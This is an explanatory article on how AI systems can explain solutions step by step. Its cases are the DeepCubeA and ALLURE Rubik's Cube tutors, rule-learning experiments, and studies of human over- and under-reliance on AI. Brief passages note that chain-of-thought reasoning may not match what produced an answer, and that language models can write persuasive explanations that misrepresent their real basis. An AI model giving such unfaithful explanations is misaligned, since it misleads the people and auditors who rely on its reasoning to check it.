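# Working with AI on Complex Problems through Step-by-Step Explanations

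## What is a step-by-step explanation from an AI, and what is it for?

A step-by-step explanation, or stepwise explanation, presents a solution as a sequence of steps, each of which the reader should understand before moving on to the next. Worked solutions in algebra textbooks and beginner's guides to puzzles are examples, and AI systems can write such explanations too. AI systems now solve problems that most people, and in some cases all people, cannot. Someone who receives only the answer to such a problem may have something correct and useful, but they have little basis for deciding whether to believe it, cannot easily adapt it, and may be no better at solving the next problem.

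In *How explainable artificial intelligence can help humans innovate* (2021), the computer scientist Forest Agostinelli used the Rubik's Cube to illustrate the difficulty. Agostinelli helped build DeepCubeA, a program that learned to solve the cube by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards for good outcomes. Its neural network estimates how many turns a scrambled cube is from being solved. A search procedure uses those estimates to decide which sequences of turns to explore, until it finds one that solves the cube. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ configurations, and DeepCubeA needs no human guidance to solve it.

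Agostinelli's laboratory put the Rubik's Cube solver on a website where anyone could watch it work. Agostinelli says a person would find it hard to learn to solve the cube this way. The viewer sees the turns that lead to the solution, but no reasons for them that would apply to a different scramble.

### A loop between person and program

Agostinelli proposed that the person do part of the planning, a more ambitious remedy than attaching a commentary to the solver's moves. The person first drafts a plan in steps, using intuition. The program reports whether each step is possible and how the plan could be improved. The person then revises the plan, and the two repeat the exchange until they have solved the problem.

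Agostinelli, Mavalankar and colleagues (2021) defined the loop more exactly, with school students in mind, in *Designing Children's New Learning Partner*. A plan is a series of subgoals, and a subgoal is a partial configuration of the cube in which some stickers must be in particular places and the rest may be anywhere. The white cross, a common first subgoal, fixes the white edge pieces and leaves nearly everything else free. The program gets from one subgoal to the next using a stock of short sequences of turns, each of which moves certain pieces and leaves others in place.

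Suppose a student proposes to solve the cube by making the white cross, then placing the white corners, then finishing the middle layer and the last layer. The program tries to get from each subgoal to the next and shows the student where it failed. The failed step may be impossible, as when it requires flipping a single edge piece and leaving the rest of the cube unchanged, or the program may not yet have a good enough sequence of turns. The student can then suggest a new subgoal or a new sequence, or ask the program for one. If the program cannot get from subgoal 4 to subgoal 5, it can try to go straight to subgoal 6. If that works, it can look for a replacement for subgoal 5 among the configurations it passed through.

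The loop stops when the student has a solution that the student understands. DeepCubeA on its own stops when it has a solution.

In the essay, Agostinelli reported that the algorithm could already consider a human plan for the cube, suggest improvements, recognize plans that do not work and find alternatives that do. The team's next step was to build an interface that would teach people. Agostinelli hoped to extend the approach to other pathfinding problems (those with a starting point, a goal and a set of permitted moves), such as navigation, chemical synthesis and theorem proving. He also hoped that person and program would reach a kind of mutual understanding, and that their exchanges would lead to new discoveries.

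Even the essay's present-tense claims call for some caution, because it describes no test with users. The design paper, published a few months later, describes the collaborative program mostly in the future tense. In *ALLURE*, Lakkaraju, Hassan and colleagues demonstrated a tutoring prototype that could find and explain its own way to the white cross, but they still listed building on a user's strategy as future work. In *Specifying Goals to Deep Neural Networks with Answer Set Programming* (2024), Agostinelli, Panta and Khandelwal supplied one missing piece, a solver that pursues whatever partial configuration a person specifies, with no retraining for each new goal. A program needs that ability to try out a user's plan, but having it does not show that the user learns anything. Evidence of learning was still thin in late 2025, when Vancore, Ocumpaugh and colleagues, in *Student Engagement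 in AI-Assisted Complex Problem Solving*, reported a pilot with 31 students that covered only the white cross and had no comparison group.

### Paths, methods and records

The website's visitors saw a solution path, the particular moves that solve one instance of a problem. They needed a general method that a person can remember and reuse on new instances. The two can differ greatly in length. In a comparison that Vancore and colleagues reproduce, a beginner's method takes 216 moves to solve one particular scrambled cube, while running the scramble backwards takes 19, but those 19 moves won't solve a cube that was scrambled differently.

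A general method also has to include tests for deciding what to do, which a path can leave out. Agostinelli and colleagues give the example of a sequence that swaps three edge pieces in the last layer. It is useful only if the first two layers are complete and three edges are out of place in the right way, so a learner has to know these conditions as well as the turns. A list of moves with a sentence of commentary on each is still a path if it leaves out the conditions.

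The Towers of Hanoi puzzle shows how compactly a method can describe many solutions. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, there are 27 positions. In *Explainable Pathfinding for Inscrutable Planners with Inductive Logic Programming*, Agostinelli, Panta and colleagues (2022) had a program learn rules that cover all 27 rather than print a solution for each. They then reduced those rules to a three-part summary organized around the largest disk.

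The rules in that work came from the planner's solutions. The planner used breadth-first search, trying all the short sequences of moves before any longer ones, and never reasoned about the largest disk. The summary is a good explanation of how to solve the puzzle, but it is not a record of how the program solved it. For DeepCubeA, a full record would be a long list of configurations with a number beside each, which would be almost useless to a learner.

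Whether this gap matters depends on what the reader wants to know. It is harmless with the cube, since anyone can carry out the turns and look at the result. A mathematician reading a proof can also ignore where the steps came from, as long as they are valid. But an auditor who wants to know whether a lending system used an applicant's postcode needs a record of what the system did, and a plausible justification written afterwards would be misleading. The same issue arises with language models, which often write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before or alongside an answer. This reasoning is faithful to the extent that it matches what produced the answer, and legible to the extent that a reader can easily follow and check it. Training a model for one of these separate properties does not necessarily improve the other.

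### Checking, learning and steering

People ask for steps for at least three reasons, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

Sometimes the reader wants to check the answer. To measure how well readers do this, an experimenter has to count both the errors they catch and the correct answers they wrongly change, because a reader who objects to everything will catch every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring checking tasks with signal detection theory, a statistical framework that separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general inclination to say yes or no.

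When the reader wants to learn, an explanation should be judged by how well they later solve new problems without the AI. Their results with the AI's help are not a substitute, because a student who copies 19 moves from a screen ends up with a solved cube every time, whether or not they have learned to solve it.

Sometimes the person wants to steer, by changing the goal, rejecting a step or supplying something that the program does not know. Steering should be measured by the quality of the joint result, but the AI may have been responsible for all of it. Peh and colleagues, who are developing a workplace test, call the success rate of the easiest strategy, handing in the AI's own output, the "AI floor" of a task. If *c* is that floor and *P* is a person's chance of success with the AI, the task gives 1 − *c*/*P* times as much information about the person as it would if copying never worked.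 If the AI alone succeeds 85 percent of the time and a person working with it succeeds 92 percent of the time, that factor is 1 − 0.85/0.92, or about 0.08. A good joint result is therefore evidence of good steering only when compared with what the AI produces by itself.

The Rubik's Cube shows that an explanation can serve one of these purposes and not another. A reader can easily check the 19-move path but learns nothing from it. The beginner's method teaches a great deal, but its solution takes too many moves to satisfy anyone who cares about the number.

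### Relying too much and too little

Checking and steering an AI both require a person to decide when to rely on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental studies, gives the standard terms for the two ways of getting this wrong: over-reliance, which is accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference, so agreeing with a system that happens to be accurate is not enough.

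Suppose an AI answers 100 problems and gets 85 right. A person who accepts every answer scores 85, with 15 cases of over-reliance. A second person reads the steps and fixes 10 of the 15 errors, but also changes 3 right answers to wrong ones. That person scores 85 + 10 − 3 = 92, with 5 cases of over-reliance and 3 of under-reliance.

The second person rejected 13 answers in all. Someone who rejected 13 answers at random would reject about 2 wrong answers and about 11 right ones. If the problems are yes-or-no, rejecting a wrong answer always corrects it, and rejecting a right one always introduces an error.

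| What the person does | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 85 |
| Rejects 13 answers after reading the steps | 10 | 3 | 92 |
| Rejects 13 answers at random | about 2 | about 11 | about 76 |

The last two people are equally skeptical, so the 16-point difference between them comes entirely from knowing which answers to doubt. Steps therefore improve a check only if they help the reader tell right answers from wrong ones. If they make every answer look more convincing, they push the reader toward accepting everything, and if they make every answer look doubtful, the reader loses more right answers than they gain.

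The final score can hide this. Suppose the random rejecter now receives fluent, persuasive steps and stops objecting. The score rises from 76 to 85, so an experimenter who recorded only accuracy would conclude that explanations had helped by 9 points, although the reader now catches no errors.

Readers also need to distinguish wrong answers from right ones more reliably as AI improves. With 85 right answers and 15 wrong ones, rejecting answers does more good than harm only if the reader is more than 85/15, or nearly six, times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. The careful reader in the example easily exceeds that ratio, rejecting 67 percent of the wrong answers and under 4 percent of the right ones. If the AI were right on 99 problems out of 100, the required ratio would be 99, and the same reader would make the results worse.

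People seem only modestly able to tell correct AI advice from wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer in only 34 percent of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, they gave up their own correct answer in 20 percent of cases. That difference is better than chance, but not by much. People rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, partly because the AI was usually right. These were short classification tasks, very different from following a proof or a plan, so the percentages themselves may not carry over.

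The definitions above grade each decision by its outcome, but *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that this is a poor way to judge a decision-maker, who cannot know the outcome in advance. The paper contrasts it with "strategy-graded" reliance, which is appropriate when a person defers to an AI they can expect to outperform them. Someone who would score 60 alone, and who cannot tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, does well to accept all 100. That person over-relies 15 times when graded by outcome but makes no mistake when graded by strategy. Useful steps would change the sensible strategy. If reading them lets the same person fix 10 errors while losing 3 right answers, accepting everything gives up 7 points, and the person has to decide whether those points are worth the time it takes to read 100 explanations.

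## How can a program that solves the Rubik's Cube teach people to solve it?

DeepCubeA produces solution paths, but a person learning the cube needs a general method. Its developers have spent several years trying to derive such a method from those paths, and their tutoring system, ALLURE, is the most developed attempt.

### How DeepCubeA finds a solution

Trial and error works poorly on a Rubik's Cube because only one configuration counts as solved, and random turns will almost never reach it. A program that started from scrambled cubes would hardly ever earn a reward. In *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search*, Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues (2019) instead started with a solved cube, scrambled it with between 1 and 30 random turns, and trained a neural network to estimate how many turns would solve it again.

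The network improves its estimates by looking one turn ahead. If *J*(*s*) is the current estimate for configuration *s*, the improved estimate is

*J*′(*s*) = min over all 12 turns *a* of [1 + *J*(*s* after turn *a*)],

with *J* fixed at 0 for the solved cube. If the most promising of the 12 neighboring configurations has an estimate of 6, for example, the new estimate for *s* is 7. The estimates become accurate first for cubes one turn from solved, then for cubes two turns away, and so on outward. Training took 36 hours and 10 billion examples.

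To solve a particular cube, the program builds a tree of possible turns. It scores each configuration by adding the estimated number of turns remaining to 0.6 times the number already made, and explores those with the lowest scores first. Giving less weight to the turns already made saves memory and usually time, but the solution may be slightly longer than necessary. DeepCubeA solved all 1,000 test cubes, and 60.3 percent of its solutions were as short as possible. The rest were two or four quarter-turns longer. Solvers have since improved, and *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Rubik's Cubes* (Chervov et al., 2025) reports shortest solutions more than 98 percent of the time.

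A learner could not imitate this search, which generates about 6.6 million configurations for an average solution. The solutions do contain some familiar patterns, but the program does not label them or give their purpose. For example, about 13 percent of all runs of three turns have the form *a b a*⁻¹, in which the third turn undoes the first, a standard trick for moving one piece without disturbing others.

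### Shorter solutions need more memory

The comparison of 216 moves with 19 comes from *Considerations for Comparing Video Game AI Agents with Humans*, in which Madan (2020) applied nine strategies to the same scrambled cube. Some of them appear below, with Madan's account of how the methods usually perform.

| Method | Moves for this scramble | Usual number of moves | Sequences to memorize |
|---|---|---|---|
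| Beginner's | 216 | often over 100 on average | a few |
| Fridrich (CFOP) | 71 | 55 on average | 78 to 119 |
| ZZ | 28 | low 40s on average | up to 537 |
| Thistlethwaite | 33 | at most 45 | too many for a person |
| Scramble in reverse | 19 | works only for this scramble | none |

A single scramble is a rough guide, since the ZZ method did unusually well on this one and Fridrich unusually badly. Madan's figure is also not directly comparable to DeepCubeA's average of 21.5, because Madan's "moves" include half-turns and rotations of the whole cube, while DeepCubeA's count includes only quarter-turns.

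People can generally solve the cube in fewer moves if they memorize more sequences and learn to recognize more complicated intermediate states. But even competitive solvers use far more moves than the minimum. Most use the Fridrich method, although ZZ takes fewer moves, because they care about speed and have to work from memory. A program that teaches the cube therefore has to look for something quite different from the shortest solution.

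*Trust and ethical considerations in a multi-modal, explainable AI-driven chatbot tutoring system* (Lakkaraju, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2023) defines an explanation of the cube as a set of "macro-actions" that a person can combine to solve any scramble. A macro-action is a sequence of turns with a precondition, which describes when to use it, and an effect. The preconditions should be simple, the sequences short and the whole set small enough to memorize.

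### Learning when to use a sequence

DeepCubeA can supply sequences of turns but not their preconditions. ALLURE learns those with inductive logic programming (ILP), a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules. *Inductive Logic Programming for Heuristic Search* (Panta, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition. The user supplies positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge *B*, such as which stickers are on which faces. The program then looks for a rule *H* that, together with *B*, implies all of the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Popper, the ILP program in ALLURE, tries smaller rules first, so it returns the smallest one that works.

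In a small example, the cube has the white center on top, the orange center on the right and the blue center in front, and the white cross is complete except for the white-orange edge piece. One of ALLURE's macro-actions is D′ F′ R F. D, F and R mean quarter-turns of the bottom (down), front and right faces, clockwise when looking straight at the face, and a prime mark means counterclockwise.

Suppose the missing piece is at the bottom of the orange face, with its white sticker on that face and its orange sticker on the yellow face underneath. D′ brings the piece around to the bottom of the front face. F′ lifts it into the middle layer, which also moves a finished piece of the cross out of place. R moves the missing piece up into its slot with the white sticker on top, and F puts the finished piece back.

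To learn when this sequence works, Popper needs examples of success and failure. Three will do for an illustration:

| Cube | White sticker is on | Orange sticker is on | Does D′ F′ R F place the piece? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | orange face | yellow face | yes |
| 2 | blue face | yellow face | no |
| 3 | orange face | white face | no |

The rule "the orange sticker is on the yellow face" covers cube 1 but also cube 2. The rule "the white sticker is on the orange face" also wrongly covers cube 3, where the piece is in the right slot but flipped. A rule with both conditions covers only cube 1.

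That rule is still too narrow. If the learner turns the whole cube so that the blue center is on the right, the same four turns place a white-blue piece in the matching position. With this as another positive example, any rule that mentions orange fails. Lakkaraju and colleagues give a precondition that covers all four pieces of the cross without naming the second color: the white sticker is on the face that matches the piece's other sticker, and that other sticker is on the yellow face. A learner can check this by looking.

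Popper could not have found this rule without a way to express "the face that matches the other sticker". People choose this vocabulary, and the designers also supply common-sense facts, such as that a sticker cannot be in two places at once. The rules are readable partly because people chose which features of the cube to describe.

### Building a graph of subgoals

A learner with a badly scrambled cube needs to know how to reach a position where one of these rules applies. ALLURE organizes its rules as a graph, in which each node is a subgoal and each connection is a sequence of turns leading from one subgoal to another. As Vancore and colleagues describe it, the algorithm works backwards from the goal:

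1. Put the goal, such as the white cross, into the graph as its only node.
2. Use DeepCubeA to find paths to the goal from many different configurations.
3. Group the configurations according to their paths, treating symmetrical cases as the same.
4. Take the group closest to the goal and use ILP to learn a rule for it. Configurations in the group are the positive examples and all others are the negative ones. The rule defines a new subgoal.
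5. Repeat the process until the subgoals cover every possible configuration.

The second step requires a solver that can work toward a goal that specifies only part of the cube, which the original DeepCubeA could not do. The ALLURE team trained a new version with hindsight experience replay, a technique that treats a configuration the program happened to reach as if it had been the goal.

Cubes 1 and 2 show how subgoals might simplify the graph. F′ R F finishes cube 2, so the algorithm could make cube 2's position a subgoal. Cube 1 can reach that subgoal with one turn, D′. If the piece is at the bottom of the left or back face, again with its white sticker on the side, the learner can also reach the subgoal by turning the bottom layer. One instruction then covers all four cases: turn the bottom layer until the piece is at the front, then do F′ R F.

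The version that Lakkaraju, Khandelwal and colleagues described in 2023 more directly controls how much people have to memorize. It takes the shortest available sequence, learns a precondition for it, and applies it to every sample cube that matches. It learns another sequence only when some cubes remain unsolved and no existing rule applies to them.

It is unclear how well this scales, since the best complete demonstration is still the three-disk Towers of Hanoi. The first graph in *Explainable Pathfinding for Inscrutable Planners with Inductive Logic Programming* had 15 nodes for the puzzle's 27 positions, a small saving, so most of the benefit came from simplifying the graph afterwards. ALLURE's worked examples for the cube cover only the white cross.

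Panta and colleagues had difficulty with a puzzle of intermediate size, the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid with 181,440 solvable positions. They had Popper learn rules for estimating the distance to the solution, and scored the estimates on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Training on every position gave a score of −0.42 with an eight-hour limit and 0.36 with a 120-hour limit. Training on a sample of positions often worked better, probably because Popper only returns rules with no exceptions, and a rule is more likely to fail when it is tested against more negative examples.

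One version of the experiment, which reused earlier rules to build later ones, added about 6,000 rules. A person could perhaps read any one of them, but nobody could memorize them all. These results make it doubtful that ALLURE's method would scale up without much more help from its designers, though they don't show that its graph would fail on the whole cube, because estimating distances is a different task from describing subgoals.

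### What the student sees

ALLURE's screen has three parts. The tutorial on the left has nine short scenarios with animations of solutions that DeepCubeA found. The student can play the steps forward or rewind them. In the middle, the student can turn or reset a three-dimensional cube and see its hidden faces in a mirror. A chatbot on the right, called ALLY, explains the solutions in words. The software uses a template to translate each part of a logical rule into an English sentence, then puts the sentences in a readable order.

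The designers also wanted students to contribute their own ideas. A student could propose a subgoal by coloring in part of a virtual cube and leaving the other stickers gray. To propose a sequence, the student could describe it in words or give examples of its use. If the student gave examples, ILP would work out a rule from them, and the chatbot would state the rule in English for the student to confirm. The 2022 demonstration by Lakkaraju and colleagues did not include these features, but the 2023 paper describes them in the present tense. The 2025 pilot did not test them, because every student had the same goal, the white cross.

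In the original 2021 design, Agostinelli and colleagues planned to collect common descriptions of cube positions from hobbyists' websites and store them in a knowledge graph, a database of objects and the relations between them. The program would use the graph to answer yes-or-no questions about a cube, such as whether the first layer is complete. A decision tree, a flowchart of such questions, would then lead to a sequence of turns. Students could follow the flowchart easily, but it is limited to questions that somebody has thought to include. ILP, by contrast, can combine simple relations into new conditions, as with the matching face in the white-cross rule.

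A sample conversation in the 2023 paper shows that explaining a rule clearly is only part of tutoring. The student swears at the chatbot twice before asking politely for help. The chatbot explains the white-orange piece and the turns that place it, but the student replies, "I did not understand a thing", and adds an insult. The chatbot responds to the insult by warning that it will report the student. The example demonstrates the language filter, which works as intended, but a good tutor would also have tried another explanation.

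### The 2025 pilot

Vancore and colleagues examined activity logs and test scores from 31 students at a large university in the southeastern United States. The researchers encouraged the students to try at least one practice scenario, then challenged them to make the white cross from a simple scramble and from a harder one. The students took between 30 minutes and 2 hours. On average, they started about two challenges and completed about one.

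The students made little use of the guided parts of the system. On average, 87 percent of a student's moves took place outside any AI-guided task, in ordinary experimenting with a digital cube. Another 11 percent took place in the challenges and only 2 percent in the practice scenarios.

The researchers sorted the students into three clusters by how they had used ALLURE. "Challengers" made an unusually large share of their moves in the challenges. "Explorers" practiced the most and completed about as many challenges as the Challengers. "Emerging Strategists" used little guidance and completed the fewest challenges. The paper's table of average usage scores suggests there were roughly 6 Challengers, 8 Explorers and 17 Emerging Strategists. The scores are standardized, so they must average zero across all 31 students, and these cluster sizes bring the averages very close to zero.

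Before and after the session, the students took a mental rotation test, in which they had to recognize a drawing of a three-dimensional object after it had been turned. The average score rose from 0.58 to 0.63 out of 1. The researchers compared the clusters using normalized gain. For students who improved, this is the fraction of the possible improvement that they achieved, so a student who went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have a gain of 0.5. For students whose scores fell, it is the loss as a fraction of the original score.

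The Challengers' normalized gain was 0.51 higher than the Explorers'. This is a large difference, but the paper gives two versions of its 95 percent credible interval, the range that has a 95 percent chance of containing the true value, according to the statistical model. The interval in the text, −0.04 to 0.9, includes zero, but the one in the table, 0.04 to 0.96, does not. The table also presents its interval as excluding zero, so the minus sign in the text may be a typo. Either way, the estimate is based on only about six Challengers.

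Vancore and colleagues suggest that time spent on the guided challenges helped the Challengers improve, but the Explorers' results don't fit this interpretation. Explorers did the most guided practice and finished about as many challenges, yet their estimated gain was −0.01. Students also chose how to use the system, and the clusters differed beforehand, with Challengers probably more confident than Explorers in their ability to solve complex problems. Students who go straight to the challenges may simply be more likely to improve on a second attempt at a rotation test.

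The study had no control group, so even the overall rise of 0.05 could come from familiarity with the test, or from spending half an hour turning a digital cube, rather than from the AI. More importantly for a system meant to teach people the cube, the researchers did not measure unassisted performance, for example by asking students to make a white cross on a freshly scrambled cube. Students completed their challenges inside ALLURE, where they could look at DeepCubeA's solutions.

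*AI-Driven User Interface Design for Solving a Rubik's Cube* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) tested the usability of ALLURE's interface with ten people. *Designing XAI Chatbots to Enhance Self-Efficacy in Youth in Pathfinding Problem Domains* (Lookingbill, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used interviews and observation to study young people's self-efficacy, or belief in their own ability to succeed. It concluded that ALLURE's chatbot improved self-efficacy, though not equally for everyone. Greater confidence might encourage learners to keep going, but it doesn't show that they can solve a cube.

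The 2023 paper proposed a much better test, in which high school students would learn the white cross either with ALLURE or from ordinary web instructions with no chatbot, and the researchers would compare how long they took to solve it. Web instructions are a demanding comparison because they already teach a good human method. ALLURE's potential advantage is that it can respond to the cube the student is holding, which a fixed tutorial or video cannot. No results from such a trial appear to have been published as of early December 2026.

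## When do machine-made rules help people learn, and when do they hurt?

ALLURE's developers have not yet shown that people solve cubes better after studying its rules. The computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a general version of that test in 1988, as the highest of three standards for machine learning. A weak learner makes better predictions as it receives more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbols, such as logical rules. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than people who studied only the training data.

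Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) gave the first demonstration 30 years later, in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. They adapted school reading tests. Participants studied a short logic program and then answered questions about what followed from it. One sample program defines a relation *p* as two steps of another relation, *p1*, which covers both fathers and mothers. If John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, then *p* holds between John and Harry, because *p* is "grandparent" with the name removed. In the main trial, participants could not learn a relation from examples alone, but they applied it correctly once they had a definition produced by inductive logic programming, the rule-learning technique that ALLURE uses.

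*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that AI systems doing scientific research should meet the same standard, because language models can write persuasive explanations that misrepresent the basis of their conclusions.

### The Island Game

Studying a machine's rules could also leave people worse off. To find out when, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, defined the explanatory effect of a set of rules as

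*E* = *C*ₑₓ − *C*

where *C*ₑₓ is the average accuracy of people who studied examples with the machine's explanations, and *C* is the average accuracy of people who studied examples alone. Both groups take the test without explanations in front of them, so *E* measures a change in unassisted performance. The explanations are beneficial if *E* is positive and harmful if it is negative.

The rules came from MIPlain, a program that learned to win at noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) by playing it. They rely on the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty.

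| To win in | MIPlain's rule in plain words |
|---|---|
| one move | Complete a line. |
| two moves | Move so that you have exactly two pairs and your opponent has none. |
| three moves | Move so that you have exactly one pair. Your opponent's reply must leave you with no pairs, in a position where you can use the two-move rule. |

For example, number the squares 1 to 9, row by row from the top left. O moved first and is on 3, and X is on 2. O plays 9, making a pair in the right-hand column. X has to block at 6, which leaves O with no pairs. O then plays 7 and has two pairs, one along the bottom row and one on a diagonal. X has no pairs and can block only one of O's, so O wins on the next turn.

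Counting pairs saves O a lot of work. Without this shortcut, O would have to test the move to 7 by imagining X's four possible replies and finding a winning answer to each. Testing all five available moves this way would involve 20 combinations of move and reply. With the shortcut, O only has to count the pairs on the board after each move. However, the researchers gave MIPlain this shortcut. An earlier program without it, MIGO, learned rules that require the player to look ahead through the opponent's replies.

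Ai and colleagues first ran three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect. The adults already played too well to improve much, and the information overwhelmed the middle-school pupils. The researchers therefore disguised the game as the Island Game, in which the nine squares become territories on three islands. Each territory has one or more resources, and a player wins by holding a whole island or all three territories with the same resource. These winning sets match the eight lines of noughts and crosses exactly, so MIPlain's rules still work, but players are less likely to recognize the game.

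All participants learned what a pair was. They answered 15 questions, studied nine training positions and then answered 15 more, which were rotated or flipped versions of the first set. In training, everyone found out which of two moves was correct. The explained group also saw words and pictures showing why one move worked and the other did not.

The main comparison was between two groups of 29 online workers with middling initial scores. On positions that could be won in two moves, the explained group did better than the self-taught group (*p* = 0.028). On positions that took three moves, the two groups had scored about the same before training, but the explained group did worse afterward (*p* = 0.005). The groups did not differ significantly on one-move wins. The paper plots the average scores but doesn't list them.

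The evidence of harm is somewhat stronger than the evidence of benefit. A standard correction for comparing three kinds of position would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and only the harmful result would pass. A second sample, of university students, was too small to be conclusive, because its comparison of scores included only seven learners who received explanations and two who taught themselves.

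The researchers also asked some participants to describe their strategies. For two-move positions, 9 of 23 answers from students given explanations were clear and complete, compared with 1 of 9 from self-taught students. Among online workers, the figures were 2 of 37 and 1 of 33. Nobody in any group fully described the three-move strategy.

### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues explain these results with a "cognitive window", which sets two limits on a useful rule. The first concerns how complex the rule is to learn. They assume that a learner searches through possible rules, much as an inductive logic program does. Suppose a rule consists of *n* clauses, each following one of *m* patterns and containing at most *j* conditions, and there are *p* basic concepts. The number of possible rules is then

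*m*ⁿ × *p*⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ.

In the Island Game, *m* is 4 and both *p* and *j* are 2, so each additional clause multiplies the number of possible rules by 32. Judging by the written answers, online workers could manage about two clauses (roughly a thousand possible rules) and students about four (roughly a million). The three-move rule has seven clauses, which allow about 34 billion possible rules. A learner given a rule beyond their limit may remember only part of it and make mistakes by acting on that part.

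The other limit is how much a person must hold in mind to apply the rule. Ai and colleagues estimate this by counting the symbols in everything the person has to evaluate. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10, one for the board and one for each square. Working out a single move counts as 34 in their example, mostly because it involves the board before and after the move. A rule should not help if applying it requires holding as much in mind as working out the answer from the basic rules of the game. This would explain why the one-move rule made no difference, since players could already look for a line to complete. The two-move rule is short and easier to apply than looking ahead, so it is within both limits.

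The window fits all three results, but the researchers estimated the limit on clauses from written answers in the same experiment. The three-move rule is also for harder positions than the two-move rule, so the two differ in more than length. A better test would set the limit in advance and give people longer and shorter explanations of the same positions.

### Changing the order and the wording

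If length is the problem, teaching part of a rule first should help, because the learner then has less left to learn. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tried this with merge sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly merging shorter lists that are already in order. According to their program, a learner who already knows how to merge needs three clauses to describe sorting instead of five.

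Participants had to arrange pieces of fruit by weight, using a balance that compared two pieces at a time. Some learned merging before sorting and others learned sorting first. Within each order, half received machine-made explanations of merging. The researchers recruited 124 online workers and analyzed 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were near the average.

Participants who learned merging first sorted better (*p* = 0.001), but the explanations had no significant effect on scores for either task. The benefit of the order is uncertain because everyone took the sorting test last. The merging-first groups had just practiced sorting, while the others had worked on merging in between. The researchers acknowledge that recency could have affected the results.

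People evidently found efficient strategies with or without the machine's explanations. Among those who learned merging first with explanations, the number whose comparisons resembled quicksort, an efficient sorting method, rose from 7 of 20 in training to 13 in the test. In the matching group without explanations, the number whose comparisons resembled merge sort, which is also efficient, rose from 2 of 20 to 9.

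In these experiments, researchers wrote the templates that turned logical rules into English. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) had language models write the explanations instead. Participants had to find a faulty component in an electrical circuit by choosing the most informative test. With eight equally likely faults, a test that splits them four and four gives one bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven gives about 0.54 bits. Participants then tried the same strategy on blocked water pipes and on finding a number in an ordered list.

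Three language models rated the new explanations above templates from the earlier experiments, though two of these judges had also helped write explanations. Learners who read the new explanations did no better than learners who taught themselves. Short explanations by experts helped only learners who had started out stronger. These results are exploratory, but they suggest that a language model's approval should not replace testing with learners. The judges were told to reward depth and detail, which may overload beginners.

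### Tips in a virtual kitchen

Teaching a whole strategy may be unnecessary if one instruction would correct an expensive mistake. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, developed an algorithm that looks for the most useful single tip. A tip ρ has the form "if condition ψ holds, take action *a*". Let π_H be the person's current policy, or way of choosing actions, and let π_H ⊕ ρ be the same policy with the tip's action substituted wherever the condition holds. The best tip is

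ρ* = arg max over ρ of *J*(π_H ⊕ ρ),

where *J* is the expected total reward. This formula asks which tip would help most if the person followed it and otherwise carried on as before.

Testing every possible tip on people would cost too much, so the algorithm estimates the benefits from records of past games. It goes through players' decisions, replaces their choices with the tip's action wherever the tip applies, and chooses

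ρ̂ = arg max over ρ of (1/*k*) Σᵢ Σₜ *Q**(*s*ᵢₜ, *a*ᵢₜ ⊕ ρ).

Here *k* is the number of recorded games, and *s*ᵢₜ and *a*ᵢₜ are the situation and the player's action at time *t* in game *i*. *Q** is the expected reward from taking an action and playing perfectly afterwards. The method assumes that following a tip won't greatly change which situations a player gets into.

In the researchers' game, the player manages a kitchen that has to chop, cook and plate four burgers as quickly as possible. The workers have different strengths, which the player discovers by assigning them tasks.

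| Worker | Steps to chop | Steps to cook | Steps to plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

In the normal game, players had all three workers for three rounds. In the disrupted game, they had all three for two rounds and then played four without the chef. To collect data for the algorithm, the researchers first recorded 183 people playing the normal game and 172 playing the disrupted one, all without tips. They then randomly assigned new players, 1,317 in the normal game and 1,011 in the disrupted game, to one of four groups. One group received no tip, one received the algorithm's tip, one received the tip that earlier players had most often chosen from a list, and one received a "baseline" tip. The researchers found the baseline tip by looking for actions that are common in perfect play, regardless of how much each one matters.

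| Source of tip | Normal game | Steps in final round (best possible: 20) | Disrupted game | Steps in final round (best possible: 34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tip | none | 23.86 | none | 37.82 |
| Algorithm | Chef should never plate | 22.99 | Server should cook twice | 37.14 |
| Earlier players | Strategically leave some workers idle | 24.06 | Server should cook once | 37.62 |
| Baseline | Chef should chop once | 24.04 | Sous-chef should plate twice | 38.37 |

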